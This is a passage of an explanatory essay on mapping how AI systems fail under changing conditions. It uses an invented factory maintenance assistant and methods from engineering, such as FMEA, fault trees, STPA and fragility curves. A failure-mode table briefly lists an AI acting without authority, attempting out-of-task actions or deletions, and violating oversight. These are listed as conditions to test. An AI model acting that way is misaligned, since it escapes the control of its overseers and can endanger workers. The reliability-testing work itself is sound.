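# Fragility mapping of AI systems: finding where outputs fail when conditions change

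## What is a fragility map of an AI system?

A fragility map records how often and how badly one fixed version of an AI system fails under different combinations of conditions. A benchmark, the usual kind of test, gives a single score, the share of tasks the system gets right. A fragility map breaks that score down by conditions such as a badly typed question, a missing document or a software tool that timed out. Fragility here means how easily a system fails, by a stated definition of failure, as a stated condition moves away from normal.

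An invented example is an AI assistant that looks up repair procedures for factory technicians and answers questions about them. Its developers choose four kinds of trouble, apply each at three strengths, and ask the assistant the same number of questions under each of the 12 combinations. The figures, also invented, show the share of answers under each combination that would lead a technician to do the wrong thing.

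| First assistant | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the question | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Irrelevant text in the work order | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Missing sensor readings | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| Superseded procedures in the library | 8% | 10% | 12% |

The developers fixed the levels before they began. In the last row, for instance, the assistant's search returns ten documents, of which one, three or five are out of date. Over the twelve cells the failure rate averages 10%, so the developers can honestly report an accuracy of 90%. A rival assistant, tested on the same questions, has this table:

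| Second assistant | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the question | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Irrelevant text in the work order | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Missing sensor readings | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Superseded procedures in the library | 4% | 26% | 70% |

Its average is also 10%. It is clearly the better product for a factory with a tidy library, but a factory that leaves old procedures on the server should not let technicians use it. A buyer who sees only the two scores of 90% cannot know this.

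Real models differ in much the same way. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests language models on many equivalent wordings of the same question. Four of the models have accuracies within 2.8 percentage points of each other on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but they differ in how many problems they solve under most or all of the wordings. Some problems count as solved on the benchmark even though the model fails on most of the other wordings.

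*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a starker contrast between two models, Gemma and Qwen, which began with nearly identical confidence. When the models were pressured to change their answers, the probability that Qwen assigned to the correct answer fell by 0.747 on average, while Gemma's fell by only 0.151. Across six models, confidence and accuracy measured without pressure were poor predictors of performance under pressure, with rank correlations of −0.20 and +0.37. The rate at which answers flipped in a stress test was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.89 and −0.71. With only six models, one more could change these figures considerably, but they suggest that testers have to measure fragility directly.

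### Stressors, failures and the operating envelope

The rows of the two tables are stressors, the conditions that testers vary. The columns are severity levels, which show how strongly the testers apply a stressor on a scale fixed in advance. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tests seven families of stressor at five levels and finds that one model breaks down under extra context that another handles cleanly. A wrong part number may waste an hour, while a wrong procedure for cutting the power may kill someone, so a map also needs to note the consequences of failure beside each rate, separately from the severity levels.

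A failure is any result that the people responsible for the system have declared, before testing, to be wrong or unacceptable. A failure mode is a repeatable way of producing such a result. Two of the assistant's failure modes are presenting a superseded procedure as current and filling in a missing sensor reading with a guess.

Test results can depend heavily on how failure is defined, as older engineering work shows. In *Using component test data to develop failure probabilities and improve seismic performance*, Holman and Chou shook a cabinet of electrical controls, of a kind common in nuclear power plants, to learn how it would behave in an earthquake. For the relays and starters inside, they counted the first sign of chatter, an unwanted flicker of the electrical contacts, as failure. The cabinet went through about 20 strong shaking tests before it showed significant damage. An engineer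 who counted only structural damage would have recorded no failures in those tests, even if the relays had chattered.

The choice of what counts as failure also affects what people do about the result. *A Framework for Fragility* (Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues, 2025), which compares how different fields use the word "fragility", gives the example of a mayor worried about wildfire. If failure means that a hectare burns, the remedies are clearing vegetation and banning barbecues in dry months. If it means that a house burns down, fire-resistant building materials also become an option, and the city needs different data and a different department.

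The operating envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which someone claims the system is reliable. The assistant's envelope should include superseded procedures if real factories have them, but not questions in a language that no technician at the site speaks.

### What a reliability claim needs

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence to be valid. They draw these as the corners of a "reliability triangle". The invented assistants show what goes wrong when a corner is missing.

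"10% failures" has no settled meaning until failure is defined. The assistant might find two contradictory procedures, decline to choose between them and refer the technician to a supervisor. Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour, while a scorer who wanted an answer to every question would count it as an error. Pan and colleagues would also count unacceptable processes as failures, such as an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy, even when the final answer is right.

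Without an envelope, the failure rate can be almost anything, depending on the test. The second assistant fails 1% of the time on lightly misspelt questions and 70% of the time when half of its documents are out of date. A seller can choose a test that gives either figure, and both would be accurate. Pan and colleagues therefore want the envelope to specify the intended users, the distribution of inputs, the assumptions about tools, the expected drift in context and the adversarial conditions.

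The evidence consists of tests before release, and monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. If the developers change the model, the prompt, a tool or a policy, Pan and colleagues want the change documented and the affected parts tested again, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold. A fragility map made before such a change may be a poor guide to the current system, even if the system's name is the same.

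Their own example is also a maintenance assistant. The search retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it. No single component seems to have failed. Developers who tested only the language model, on correct documents, would miss the problem. They would find it only if their definition of failure covered the technician's action and their envelope included a library with superseded documents. The triangle is an argument, not an experimental finding, but each of its corners seems hard to reject.

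### Fragility, risk and resilience

People often use fragility and risk as if they were the same thing. Margalef and colleagues define fragility as the ease with which an object fails, and risk as the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences. How often the stressful condition occurs enters through that probability:

P(failure) = Σ P(failure | s) × P(s)

Here, s is a level of stress, P(s) is how often it occurs, and P(failure | s) is the probability of failure at that level. The sum runs over all levels.

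They give an example with made-up figures. In Japan, the probability of an earthquake is 0.2, and a building has a 0.3 probability of collapsing if one strikes. In Spain, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.6. Neither building collapses without an earthquake. The Spanish building is therefore twice as likely to collapse if an earthquake strikes, but its overall probability of collapse is only 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the Japanese building.

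The same arithmetic applies to the second assistant, which fails 70% of the time at the worst level of superseded procedures at both factories. If one question in 200 falls in that cell, it contributes about 0.35 failures per 100 questions. If one in five does, it contributes 14. To estimate its risk, a factory has to multiply the failure rate by how often the condition occurs there, and then by the harm a failure would do. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. Kennedy, Cornell and colleagues (1980), in *Probabilistic Seismic Safety Study of an Existing Nuclear Power Plant*, first estimated how often the ground at the Oyster Creek plant would shake at a given strength. They then estimated fragility, the probability that structures and equipment would fail at that strength, and described how to combine the two.

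Resilience is the capacity to recover from failure. An assistant might often give outdated advice and still be resilient, if a second check catches the error within seconds and withdraws the instruction. Another might almost never fail but lack resilience, because the factory has no way to notice when it does. A table of failure rates doesn't show how resilient an assistant is unless the testers also record what happened after each failure.

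Margalef and colleagues sort the ways of measuring fragility into five:

- Critical stress: the least stress that makes the object fail, such as the smallest number of outdated documents that turns a correct answer into a wrong one.
- Damage condition: whether the object fails at one chosen level of stress, as in a pass-or-fail stress test of a bank.
- Conditional probability: how likely failure is at a given level of stress, which is what each cell of the two tables holds.
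- Unconditional probability: how likely failure is overall, with every level of stress weighted by how often it occurs.
- Composite index: a score built from indicators that supposedly go along with failure, such as the age of the manual library and the number of tools.

The first two are poorly suited to language models because the same input can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. An index is easy to compute but hard to interpret. If one country scores 2 and another 4 on an index of state fragility, it is unclear what the two-point difference means in practice. If fragility is measured by the unconditional probability, a building becomes more fragile when earthquakes become more frequent, even if the building itself has not changed. The conditional probability is more useful for a map of an AI system because it separates the system's behaviour from how often each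 condition occurs where the system is used.

### Where the term comes from

"Fragility mapping" is not a standard term in AI, and papers use "fragility" in different ways. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) applies the word to tasks that a model fails when they are batched with others. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) applies it to a single prediction and tracks how support for that prediction collapses as evidence is removed step by step. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) treats it as one component of a model's response to a changed input.

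Fragility mapping has precedents in engineering and mathematics. Structural and nuclear engineers plot fragility curves, which give the probability of failure at each strength of shaking. Holman and Chou contrast this with qualification testing, which shows that a component survives a required level but not where it would break. An ordinary benchmark is closer to a qualification test. Holman and Chou also point out that engineers can in principle define fragility for any input condition, so the idea can apply to outdated manuals as well as earthquakes. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) uses the word "mapping" and treats fragility as sensitivity to variability beyond a threshold, as with a coffee cup that survives a thousand small knocks but not one large one. Its mapping is a mathematical function rather than a table of conditions.

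In the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, *brittle* describes software that works but breaks easily when its environment or configuration changes. *Brittle System Analysis*, by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, represents the idea with two curves. A brittle system performs very well within its tolerances but drops steeply outside them, while a "ductile" one performs less well within them but declines gently. The two invented assistants differ in roughly this way. The perturbation test comes from machine learning. Testers deliberately change an input or its setting, often in a way that leaves the correct answer the same, and check whether the system still gives it.

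### Building a map

Holman and Chou's procedure for testing equipment already has most of the steps for making a fragility map: choosing representative components, identifying how they fail, listing the factors that matter, and raising the load until something fails. They judged a full statistical curve impractical because it would take hundreds or thousands of identical components. Software testers don't have this problem, because they can run the same version as often as their budget allows. But software can face far more conditions, so the list of factors for an AI system is longer.

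1. Define failure. The developers write down which outcomes and which processes they will count, and how serious each one is.
2. List the conditions. They set out the operating envelope, choose stressors from inside it and at its edges, and fix the severity levels.
3. Measure. They run the system in each cell and record failures along with the number of attempts. Combinations multiply quickly: four stressors at three levels, each of which may also be absent, make 255 different stressed conditions. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a way to run only the tests with one or two stressors, which here would be 66, and to predict the other 189.
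4. Search. A table covers only what somebody thought to list, so testers also use automated methods that look for failures outside it.
5. Group. A search produces single failures by the hundred. Testers gather them into slices, meaning describable groups of cases on which the system does markedly worse than on the rest, such as "questions about pumps whose procedure changed this year".
6. Audit. Someone checks the map against fresh cases, looks for tests that were themselves faulty, and repeats the affected measurements when the system changes.

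The order is not strict. Margalef and colleagues expect designers to go back and forth between the data and the definition of failure. If a search turns up a new kind of harm, the assistant's developers return to the first step.

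## Which conditions and failures should be on the map?

A fragility map begins with a list of conditions and failures, drawn up before any testing. Safety engineers have several methods for making this list, which differ mainly in whether the analyst starts with a single part, the accident, or the instructions that pass between parts. The maintenance assistant that passes on a superseded procedure is a hard case for all of these methods, because every part worked roughly as its designers intended.

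### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, and spacecraft builders, carmakers and hospitals later took it up. A team goes through the system part by part, or step by step, and fills in a row of a worksheet for each way in which a part could fail. A row for the assistant's search might look like this:

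- **Function:** give the language model the procedure now in force for the machine in question.
- **Failure mode:** the search returns a procedure that a newer one has replaced.
- **Cause:** the document office uploads new versions but leaves the old ones on the server, and the search ranks documents only by their similarity to the question.
- **Effect:** the model passes on outdated steps and the technician carries them out. At worst, someone opens a machine that still has power.
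- **Detection:** the technician may notice an old revision date, if the assistant displays one.
- **Control:** remove withdrawn documents from the search, and show the date beside every answer.

The row depends mostly on how the team states the search's function in the first line. If the team had written "return the ten documents most similar to the question", the search would have performed its function perfectly and the team would have had no failure to record. A team that copies its functions from the software specification will probably miss this failure, because the gap is in the specification itself.

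FMEA also makes the case harder to see because analysts normally fill in each row as if one thing has gone wrong and everything else is normal. But the old procedure hurts someone only if the model fails to detect that it is old and the technician fails to check, and those failures are listed in other rows.

### Fault trees

A fault tree shows which combinations of causes can produce a bad outcome. The analyst writes the outcome at the top, asks what could produce it, then asks the same about each cause. The analyst joins causes with AND if all of them must be present, and with OR if any one is enough.

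- A technician carries out a superseded procedure. This takes all of the following (AND):
  - The old procedure reaches the model, for either of two reasons (OR):
    - the document office never withdrew it;
    - the search index kept a copy after the office withdrew it.
  - The model presents it as current.
  - The technician does not check it against the register of procedures in force.

If the causes are independent, the analyst can multiply their probabilities. Suppose an old procedure reaches the model in 4% of questions, the model then presents it as current half the time, and technicians fail to check half the time. All three happen together in 1% of questions.

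Now suppose that half of the old documents carry a "withdrawn" stamp. When the stamp is there, the model and the technician each miss the problem 10% of the time, and when it isn't, they each miss it 90% of the time. Each still misses it 50% of the time on average, but the probability of the accident is 4% × (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.6%, because both are likely to miss the problem when the stamp is missing. Pan and colleagues likewise warn that engineers working on systems made of several AI agents should not multiply the reliabilities of the parts without evidence that the parts fail independently. The map should therefore include the missing stamp as a stressor, and engineers should test the model and the technician together.

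### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to account for accidents in which nothing has broken. STPA treats a system as a set of controllers, each of which gives instructions to something below it and receives feedback about what happened. Analysts name the losses they cannot accept and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who controls what. They use the diagram to look for unsafe control actions and work out the scenarios that would produce each one.

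Falzone and Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. All four apply to the assistant's instructions:

- It omits a necessary action, such as the step that cuts the power.
- It gives a wrong one, such as a step from a superseded procedure.
- It gives a correct one at the wrong time, such as cutting the power after the cover is off.
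- It stops too soon or continues too long, as when the list ends before the step that puts the guard back.

For each unsafe action, the analysts then look for causes in four places. The controller may behave wrongly, as when the model overlooks a date. It may get false feedback or none, as when the index marks an old procedure as current. Its instruction may never arrive, perhaps because the technician's tablet shows last month's saved page. Or the recipient may behave wrongly, as when the technician skips a step.

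Falzone and Sloss, who work at Google, say that engineers often understand the feedback path less well than the control path, and they describe a 2021 outage that began in the feedback path. A program at Google reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its allotment. It received a figure for one critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a much smaller quota. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. This closely resembles the assistant's case, because in both a sound procedure acted on false information and the human check existed in the design but not in practice.

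Each unsafe action yields a constraint that developers can test, such as "the assistant must not present a procedure as current unless the register confirms it". *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to a tool that uses a language model to do the hazard analysis. The tool's hazards include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed while validation errors are still open. A team that drafts its fragility map with a language model should expect similar hazards.

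The evidence for STPA is encouraging but comes mostly from its advocates. Falzone and Sloss report that Google found hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, ran seminars and workshops for about 60 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The staff found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook, and neither report includes a count of the hazards that STPA missed. The regulator's staff also worried that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' competence, which they had no criteria for judging.

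### Failure modes of AI systems

A team that starts with an empty worksheet can borrow from lists that others have made. Pan and colleagues offer an "AI-FMEA" with 12 failure modes, which they place on four diagnostic levels:

1. **Technical component:** the model, the data, the search or a software tool goes wrong.
2. **Operational loop:** individual outputs look plausible, but the system picks the wrong tool, trusts stale memory, skips a check or retries without end.
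3. **Agentic conduct:** the system does something it had no authority to do, or violates privacy, honesty or human oversight.
4. **Network and governance:** reliability is lost in the way that several agents, or the people responsible for them, work together.

One incident can involve several levels. Four of the rows, reworded, give an idea of the worksheet:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical cause | Sign of trouble | Control |
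|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | New users, sensors, policies or documents | Errors on a fixed set of check questions | Monitor for change; retest what it affects |
| Brittleness | 1–2 | Reliance on surface features of the input | Results move sharply after a paraphrase or a tool fault | Fixed formats; a safe fallback |
| Stale or poisoned memory | 2 | Stored notes never expire, and nobody resolves conflicts | The same unsupported claim keeps returning | Filter what enters; let old notes lapse |
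| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Vague instructions; too many permissions | Attempts to act outside the task or to delete things | Minimal permissions; an independent gate; rollback |

The worksheet has no column for effects and no scores, so it is more of a checklist than a finished FMEA. Omitting effects is reasonable because they depend on where a system is used, but a developer still has to supply them. The list also only partly covers the superseded procedure. The drift row includes changes in a document library, but for unsupported answers, Pan and colleagues suggest watching for missing citations and for contradictions with the source. If the model quoted an old procedure faithfully and cited it correctly, neither check would catch this unless the search had also returned the new procedure.

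*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) goes further down the stack, with 11 layers from processors and power supply through data and models to monitoring and agents. Teams that think only about prompts can miss failures in the lower layers. A flipped bit in memory can corrupt a model's weights without causing a crash, and a poorly timed driver update can stop a system that passed every test the day before.

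### Risk priority numbers

Lists like these quickly grow longer than anyone can test, so teams rank the entries, traditionally by risk priority number. To calculate it, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the three scores. A higher detection score means the failure is harder to notice.

Multiplying scores for severity, occurrence and detection can give a nuisance the same result as a failure that can kill. Suppose the assistant often gives a wrong part number, and the team scores this 2 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 5 for detection. The product is 90. An outdated procedure for cutting the power scores 10, 3 and 3, which also gives 90.

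These scores are only ranks, so a 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied hospital teams for whom an occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months and 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure scored 9 happens about 50 times as often as one scored 5, but the higher score raises the product by only 80%. They also compare two failures whose scores both multiply to 192. One scores 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, and the other scores 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity adds 64 to the product for the less severe failure but only 24 for the more severe one.

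This can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one in practice. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) reports the scores of a team at an English radiotherapy centre. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily ranked first, with a score of 5 × 8 × 10 = 400. Treating the wrong patient scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and did not reach the top ten. The team members also disagreed by more than five points on severity, occurrence or detection for 17 of the 34 failure modes on the initial list, before they met to agree on the scores.

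Gilmore and Rowbottom tried writing the scores side by side instead of multiplying them. They put severity first and subtracted 1 from each score so that it fitted into one digit. The wrong-patient failure became 911 and the needless coaching 479. The code keeps the three judgements visible, but it ranks an almost impossible catastrophe above a nearly catastrophic failure that happens every day. The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook replaced multiplication with an "action priority" table. Engineers look up the three scores together to find whether the need for action is high, medium or low. A table can treat a deadly failure differently from a frequent nuisance, although somebody still has to decide what goes in each cell.

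For a fragility map, the scores are useful mostly at the start, for deciding what to test first. Measured failure rates and records of use can later replace the guesses about how often each failure occurs. Severity remains a judgement, and a failure that could kill someone should probably be tested even if the product of its scores is low.

### From the operating envelope to stressors

FMEA and similar methods identify failures, but the rows of a map are conditions. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how to turn a general worry into something testable, using a driverless regional train as their example. "Lack of robustness" is too broad to measure. For a train running outdoors, it includes fog and heavy rain, which hardly matter to a vehicle inside a factory. They keep dividing the worry until each part names a condition under which a measurement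 would be meaningful, and then set a pass-or-fail requirement.

The assistant's developers can do the same with each statement in their operating envelope. With invented figures, some of the results might be:

| What the envelope allows | Stressor | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians type on a tablet with gloves on | Typing errors | 2%, 5% and 10% of characters wrong |
| Sensors sometimes drop out | Missing readings | 1, 2 and 4 of 8 readings absent |
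| The parts database is busy at shift changes | Slow tool | Replies after 5, 20 and 60 seconds |

The levels should come from the factory's own records where possible. If the database has never taken more than 20 seconds to respond, the third level tests the edge of the expected operating range, and a failure there should count for less.

The vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part is working as designed, whereas ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 defines a *triggering condition* as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. For example, a low sun might be the triggering condition, a camera that cannot cope with glare the underlying weakness, and a failure to brake the hazardous behaviour. Under the standard, manufacturers should also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on the car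 too much. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not hazardous, and manufacturers have to show that the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably small.

The assistant's problem fits this scheme better than it fits an ordinary FMEA. The triggering condition is an old procedure in the library, and the weakness is that the assistant cannot check which version is in force. Recording the two separately helps because testers vary the condition, while developers fix the weakness.

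### Assumption-based planning

Sometimes the thing that may fail is a decision. A factory manager who reads a good fragility map might conclude that technicians can work from the assistant without a supervisor. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army to examine conclusions of this kind. The method has five steps, here with the factory's plan as the example:

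1. Find the assumptions on which the plan rests. The manager assumes that the library is never more than a week out of date, that technicians look at revision dates, and that the supplier will not change the model without notice.
2. Ask which of them could plausibly break within the life of the plan. Dewar was interested in assumptions that are both vulnerable in this way and "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would have to change if they failed.
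3. Name a signpost for each, an event or a threshold that gives warning. More than five revised procedures waiting for upload would be one.
4. Take shaping actions to keep the assumption true, such as giving one person the job of withdrawing old procedures.
5. Take hedging actions in case it fails anyway, such as keeping a supervisor on call for work on live equipment.

Every assumption that the system's performance depends on and that could break is a candidate for the map, because testers can make it false and measure how the failure rate changes. The same exercise works on a recommendation written by a language model. A reader can list what must be true for the advice to hold, remove one premise at a time, and check whether the model changes its conclusion when it should. Signposts, which are observable signs that an assumption is failing, also give users a reason to stop trusting the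 map on a particular day, which a table of failure rates does not.

### How complete are the lists?

The best comparisons between analysts' lists and real incidents come from hospitals. Shebl and colleagues had two teams carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, then looked up 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' reporting database. Thirteen were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, and the hospitals recruited the teams in 2009, so the teams missed a failure that had already happened repeatedly in their own hospitals, though reading the incident reports first would have taken very little effort.

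Gilmore and Rowbottom found a similar share at the radiotherapy centre, where the team's list did not cover 13 of 38 reported incidents. Nine of those 13 were delays or scheduling problems. A team thinking about radiation doses might not have counted a late appointment as a failure, so part of the gap may come from how the team defined failure rather than from a lack of foresight. The analysis took about 30 hours of staff time, and the team added four failure modes after reviewing the incidents.

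Neither study strictly tested prediction. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* comes closer, because its incident reports arrived after the initial FMEA. Over more than 15 months, those reports revealed 16 failure modes that the analysts had missed. All these studies rely on staff to report incidents, so failures that nobody noticed or reported are missing from both the lists of failure modes and the reports used to check them.

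Language models can suggest more failures to list. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, asked four models how an automated radiotherapy planning system could fail. Experts had already analysed the system twice. The models made 190 suggestions, of which 79 were relevant, distinct and new. Experts gave only three of the 79 a risk priority number above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. The highest-rated failure was that staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it. An earlier analysis had also listed a missed quality check, but with a different cause, so this suggestion was only partly new. The models were also poor at rating risk, giving the 79 an average risk priority number of 110, against 36 from the experts. Nobody has yet compared the 79 with later incidents, and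 the models are now more than a year old.

In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) compared language models' scenarios with real events. They gave models an outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and asked for a plausible set of causes and a matching story. They then measured how closely each scenario resembled the most similar report in a held-back set of real incident reports. The best set-up produced causes about as realistic as those from earlier methods without language models. But a scenario scores well by resembling something that has already happened, so a correct warning about something new earns no credit. Mascia and colleagues present the method as a source of ideas for analysts, not as a way to predict how likely an event is.

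No list will be complete, but developers can estimate how incomplete theirs is once they begin testing. The classic method is the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for unseen species. If 1,000 test sessions reveal 12 kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 12 in 1,000. The estimate becomes unreliable if developers check it after every session and stop as soon as it looks low, because it will sometimes be low by chance.

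*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on the probability that a test session reveals a new kind of failure. Developers can check this bound as often as they like. To rule out a probability of 1%, an imaginary gambler bets that new kinds of failure are rarer than that. Each session without a new kind multiplies the gambler's money by up to 1.01, and a session with one wipes out much or all of it. If the true probability were 1% or more, the gambler could not expect to profit, so a twentyfold gain would be strong evidence that the probability is lower. In this simplified form, that gain takes at least 302 sessions without a new kind of failure. The full procedure also spreads the money over different stakes and starting times, because the probability falls as testers discover more kinds.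 On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than Good–Turing methods.

The guarantee applies to the conditions the developers drew their test sessions from, with a correction if they know how real use will differ. If nobody put an outdated procedure in the test library, thousands of clean sessions will not reveal what the assistant does with one. Developers also have to decide what counts as a new kind of failure. The guarantee ignores severity, too. A 1% chance of an unseen failure may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a wasted hour, but not if the assistant is telling people how to cut the power.

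## How is fragility measured?

Developers can count the failures at each severity of the test conditions and fit a fragility curve to the counts. The curve estimates the probability of failure at any severity, including those nobody tested. Developers can also check whether failures increase faster as conditions get worse. A manager who acts on the system's output may care more about how much an estimate can change, or how much of the data can be lost, before the decision changes.

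### Fragility curves

Engineers usually write a fragility curve as

P(failure | x) = Φ(ln(x/θ) / β)

Here, x is the intensity of the stressor, such as the share of wrong characters in a question. θ is the median failing intensity, at which half of all cases have failed, and β is the spread of failing intensities. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

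Each question can be thought of as having its own breaking point, the share of wrong characters at which the assistant first answers it incorrectly. If the breaking points are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with centre ln θ and standard deviation β, the formula gives the share of questions whose breaking point is at or below intensity x.

Suppose that θ = 0.20 and β = 0.5 for the maintenance assistant. The curve then gives these probabilities:

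| Share of characters wrong | ln(x/θ) / β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.77 | 0.3% |
| 10% | −1.39 | 8% |
| 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 1.39 | 92% |

The spread, β, determines how suddenly the assistant goes from working to failing. About two-thirds of the breaking points lie between θe^(−β) and θe^β, or 12% to 33% of characters here. If β were 0.1, the range would be only 18% to 22%, and the assistant would seem almost perfectly reliable until shortly before it stopped working.

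To get an overall failure rate, developers weight the curve by how often each intensity occurs. Suppose that 90% of a factory's questions have 5% of their characters wrong, 8% have 10% wrong and 2% have 20% wrong. The assistant then fails on about 1.9% of questions. If thicker gloves change the split to 70%, 20% and 10%, the rate rises to about 6.9%. The assistant has not changed, but someone who saw failures more than triple might well blame the latest software update.

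The formula gives a failure probability of zero when there is no stress. That is reasonable for a building without an earthquake, but an assistant gets some questions wrong even when they are typed perfectly. Testers of language models can therefore add a floor, c, which makes the curve c + (1 − c)Φ(ln(x/θ) / β). If the assistant fails on 4% of clean questions, the first factory should expect a failure rate of about 5.8% instead of 1.9%. Some testers report only a collapse point, the lowest severity level at which accuracy drops below a fixed share of the baseline.

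### Fitting a curve to test results

The standard way to estimate θ and β is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. For each candidate curve, the tester multiplies together the curve's probability of failure for every test that failed and its probability of success for every test that passed.

Suppose the assistant passes a test with 5% of characters wrong but fails at 10% and at 20%. If θ = 0.20 and β = 0.5, the probability of these results is 0.997 × 0.083 × 0.5, or about 0.04. If θ = 0.10 with the same spread, it is 0.917 × 0.5 × 0.917, or about 0.42, so the results are about ten times more likely under the second curve. A computer compares other values of θ and β in the same way to find the pair that makes the results most likely.

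But three results are far too few to estimate the spread, β. If the probability of failure jumped from 0 to 1 anywhere between 5% and 10%, these results would be certain, so the fitted spread would be close to zero. The estimate of β means little until the tests include some failures at lower intensities than some of the passes.

Engineers also use a second method, based on how far a building bends in each earthquake instead of only whether it fails. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the bending against the logarithm of the earthquake's strength, then calculate the probability that the bending exceeds a limit. This gets more information from each test, but it assumes that the data follow a straight line and scatter around it equally at all strengths.

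Mai, Konakli and Sudret (2017), in *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations*, tested both methods on a computer model of a three-storey steel frame. They subjected it to 20,000 artificial earthquakes and counted a failure when one floor moved sideways relative to the next by more than a set share of the storey's height. With so many runs, they could estimate the failure probability by counting failures among earthquakes of nearly equal strength, without assuming a shape for the fragility curve. A second method that assumed no shape gave almost identical curves.

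The table shows the peak ground acceleration at which half of the earthquakes caused failure, in multiples of gravity:

| Limit on sideways movement | No assumed shape | Lognormal, maximum likelihood | Lognormal, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 1.5% | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| 2.5% | 1.82 | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The curves from maximum likelihood were fairly accurate in most cases, although they smoothed out some detail. The straight-line method gave a median that was 19% too low at the middle limit and 15% too low at the highest. When Mai and colleagues measured earthquakes by spectral acceleration, which reflects how strongly the shaking affects a structure with this frame's natural period, the straight-line method gave a median that was 4% too low at the middle limit but 8% too high at the highest. A median that is too high makes the frame look safer than it is.

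A line that fits the data well overall can still be inaccurate in the part that determines when the structure fails. Mai and colleagues also modelled a concrete bridge column under 531 recorded earthquakes. When they used a measure of earthquake strength suited to the column, the line explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the column's movement, but the resulting fragility curves were still inaccurate for all but the lowest limit.

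*Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations* (Sudret, Mai and Konakli, 2014), an earlier version of the work, concluded that lognormal curves "differ significantly" from those with no assumed shape. The 2017 version attributes the errors mostly to the fitting method, and recommends maximum likelihood to engineers who want a lognormal curve. Both versions study structures, and breaking points in text may follow a different pattern. AI developers can usually do enough runs to plot the raw failure rate at each level beside the fitted curve and check whether they agree.

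The steel frame's results also depend heavily on choices made before the fitting. Its median failing intensity is five times as high under the loosest definition of failure as under the strictest. The maximum-likelihood spread depends on the measure of stress. It was between 0.56 and 0.70 with peak ground acceleration, but only 0.31 to 0.37 with spectral acceleration, because spectral acceleration better predicts how this particular frame will respond. Developers of the assistant might similarly find that wrong characters in part numbers and machine names predict failure better than wrong characters in the question as a whole.

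### The logistic alternative

For the components of power grids, Dunn, Kavvada and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Methods for Modeling Electrical Grid Component Failures*, use a logistic curve:

P(failure | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − a)))

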